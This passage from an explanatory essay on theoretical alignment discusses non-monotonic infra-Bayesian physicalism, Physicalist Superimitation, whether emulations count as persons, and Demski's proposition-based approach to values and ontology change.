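*Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (Ogren, 2025) removes the principle by changing the bridge transform. Roughly, the new version keeps only the conclusions under which the universe runs as few computations as the hypothesis allows. Kosoy and Appel had mentioned a similar fix, but expected it to harm the agent's ability to learn. The problem is that narrowing down the agent's beliefs can add a possibility that the agent had previously excluded. Suppose a program outputs either 1 or 2, and there is only one possible physical state. While the agent has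 no idea what the output is, the new transform implies that the universe doesn't run the program. Once the agent is certain that the output is 1, the transform implies that the universe does run it.

Ogren considers the monotonicity problem solved and the lack of a learning theory the biggest remaining gap. Without one, nobody can prove how quickly such an agent would learn or how well it would act. The theory also doesn't produce human values by itself. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) therefore describes *Physicalist Superimitation*, a proposed method that uses the theory to have an AI learn its user's values and act on them.

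### Leaving a question open

Attaching value to computations largely settles in advance whether an emulation counts as a person. If the designers define a person by the computation that a brain performs, running it on a chip is as good as running it on neurons. If they define a person by a simulation of the whole body, an emulation of the brain alone may not count. The designers have to choose between these options when they write the definition.

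Designers who assign values to propositions can value "people are healthy" and its negation, and leave the value of emulation open until they have thought about it. This helps people who don't yet know what they want, and Demski's market offers one way to use their later answers. But a supporter of utility functions can be just as noncommittal by giving the agent a probability distribution over several utility functions, or several definitions of a person. As with refinements, the main advantage of propositions is that missing values are easier to notice.

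Demski claims that reconciling ontologies may never end. The agent can still have a utility function at every stage without ever having a final one, because at each stage it has considered only finitely many propositions, and desirabilities over these that obey Jeffrey's rule come from utilities on atoms. The designers still have to decide how the agent should get from one stage to the next, since neither Jeffrey's rule nor a utility function on the old worlds determines this.
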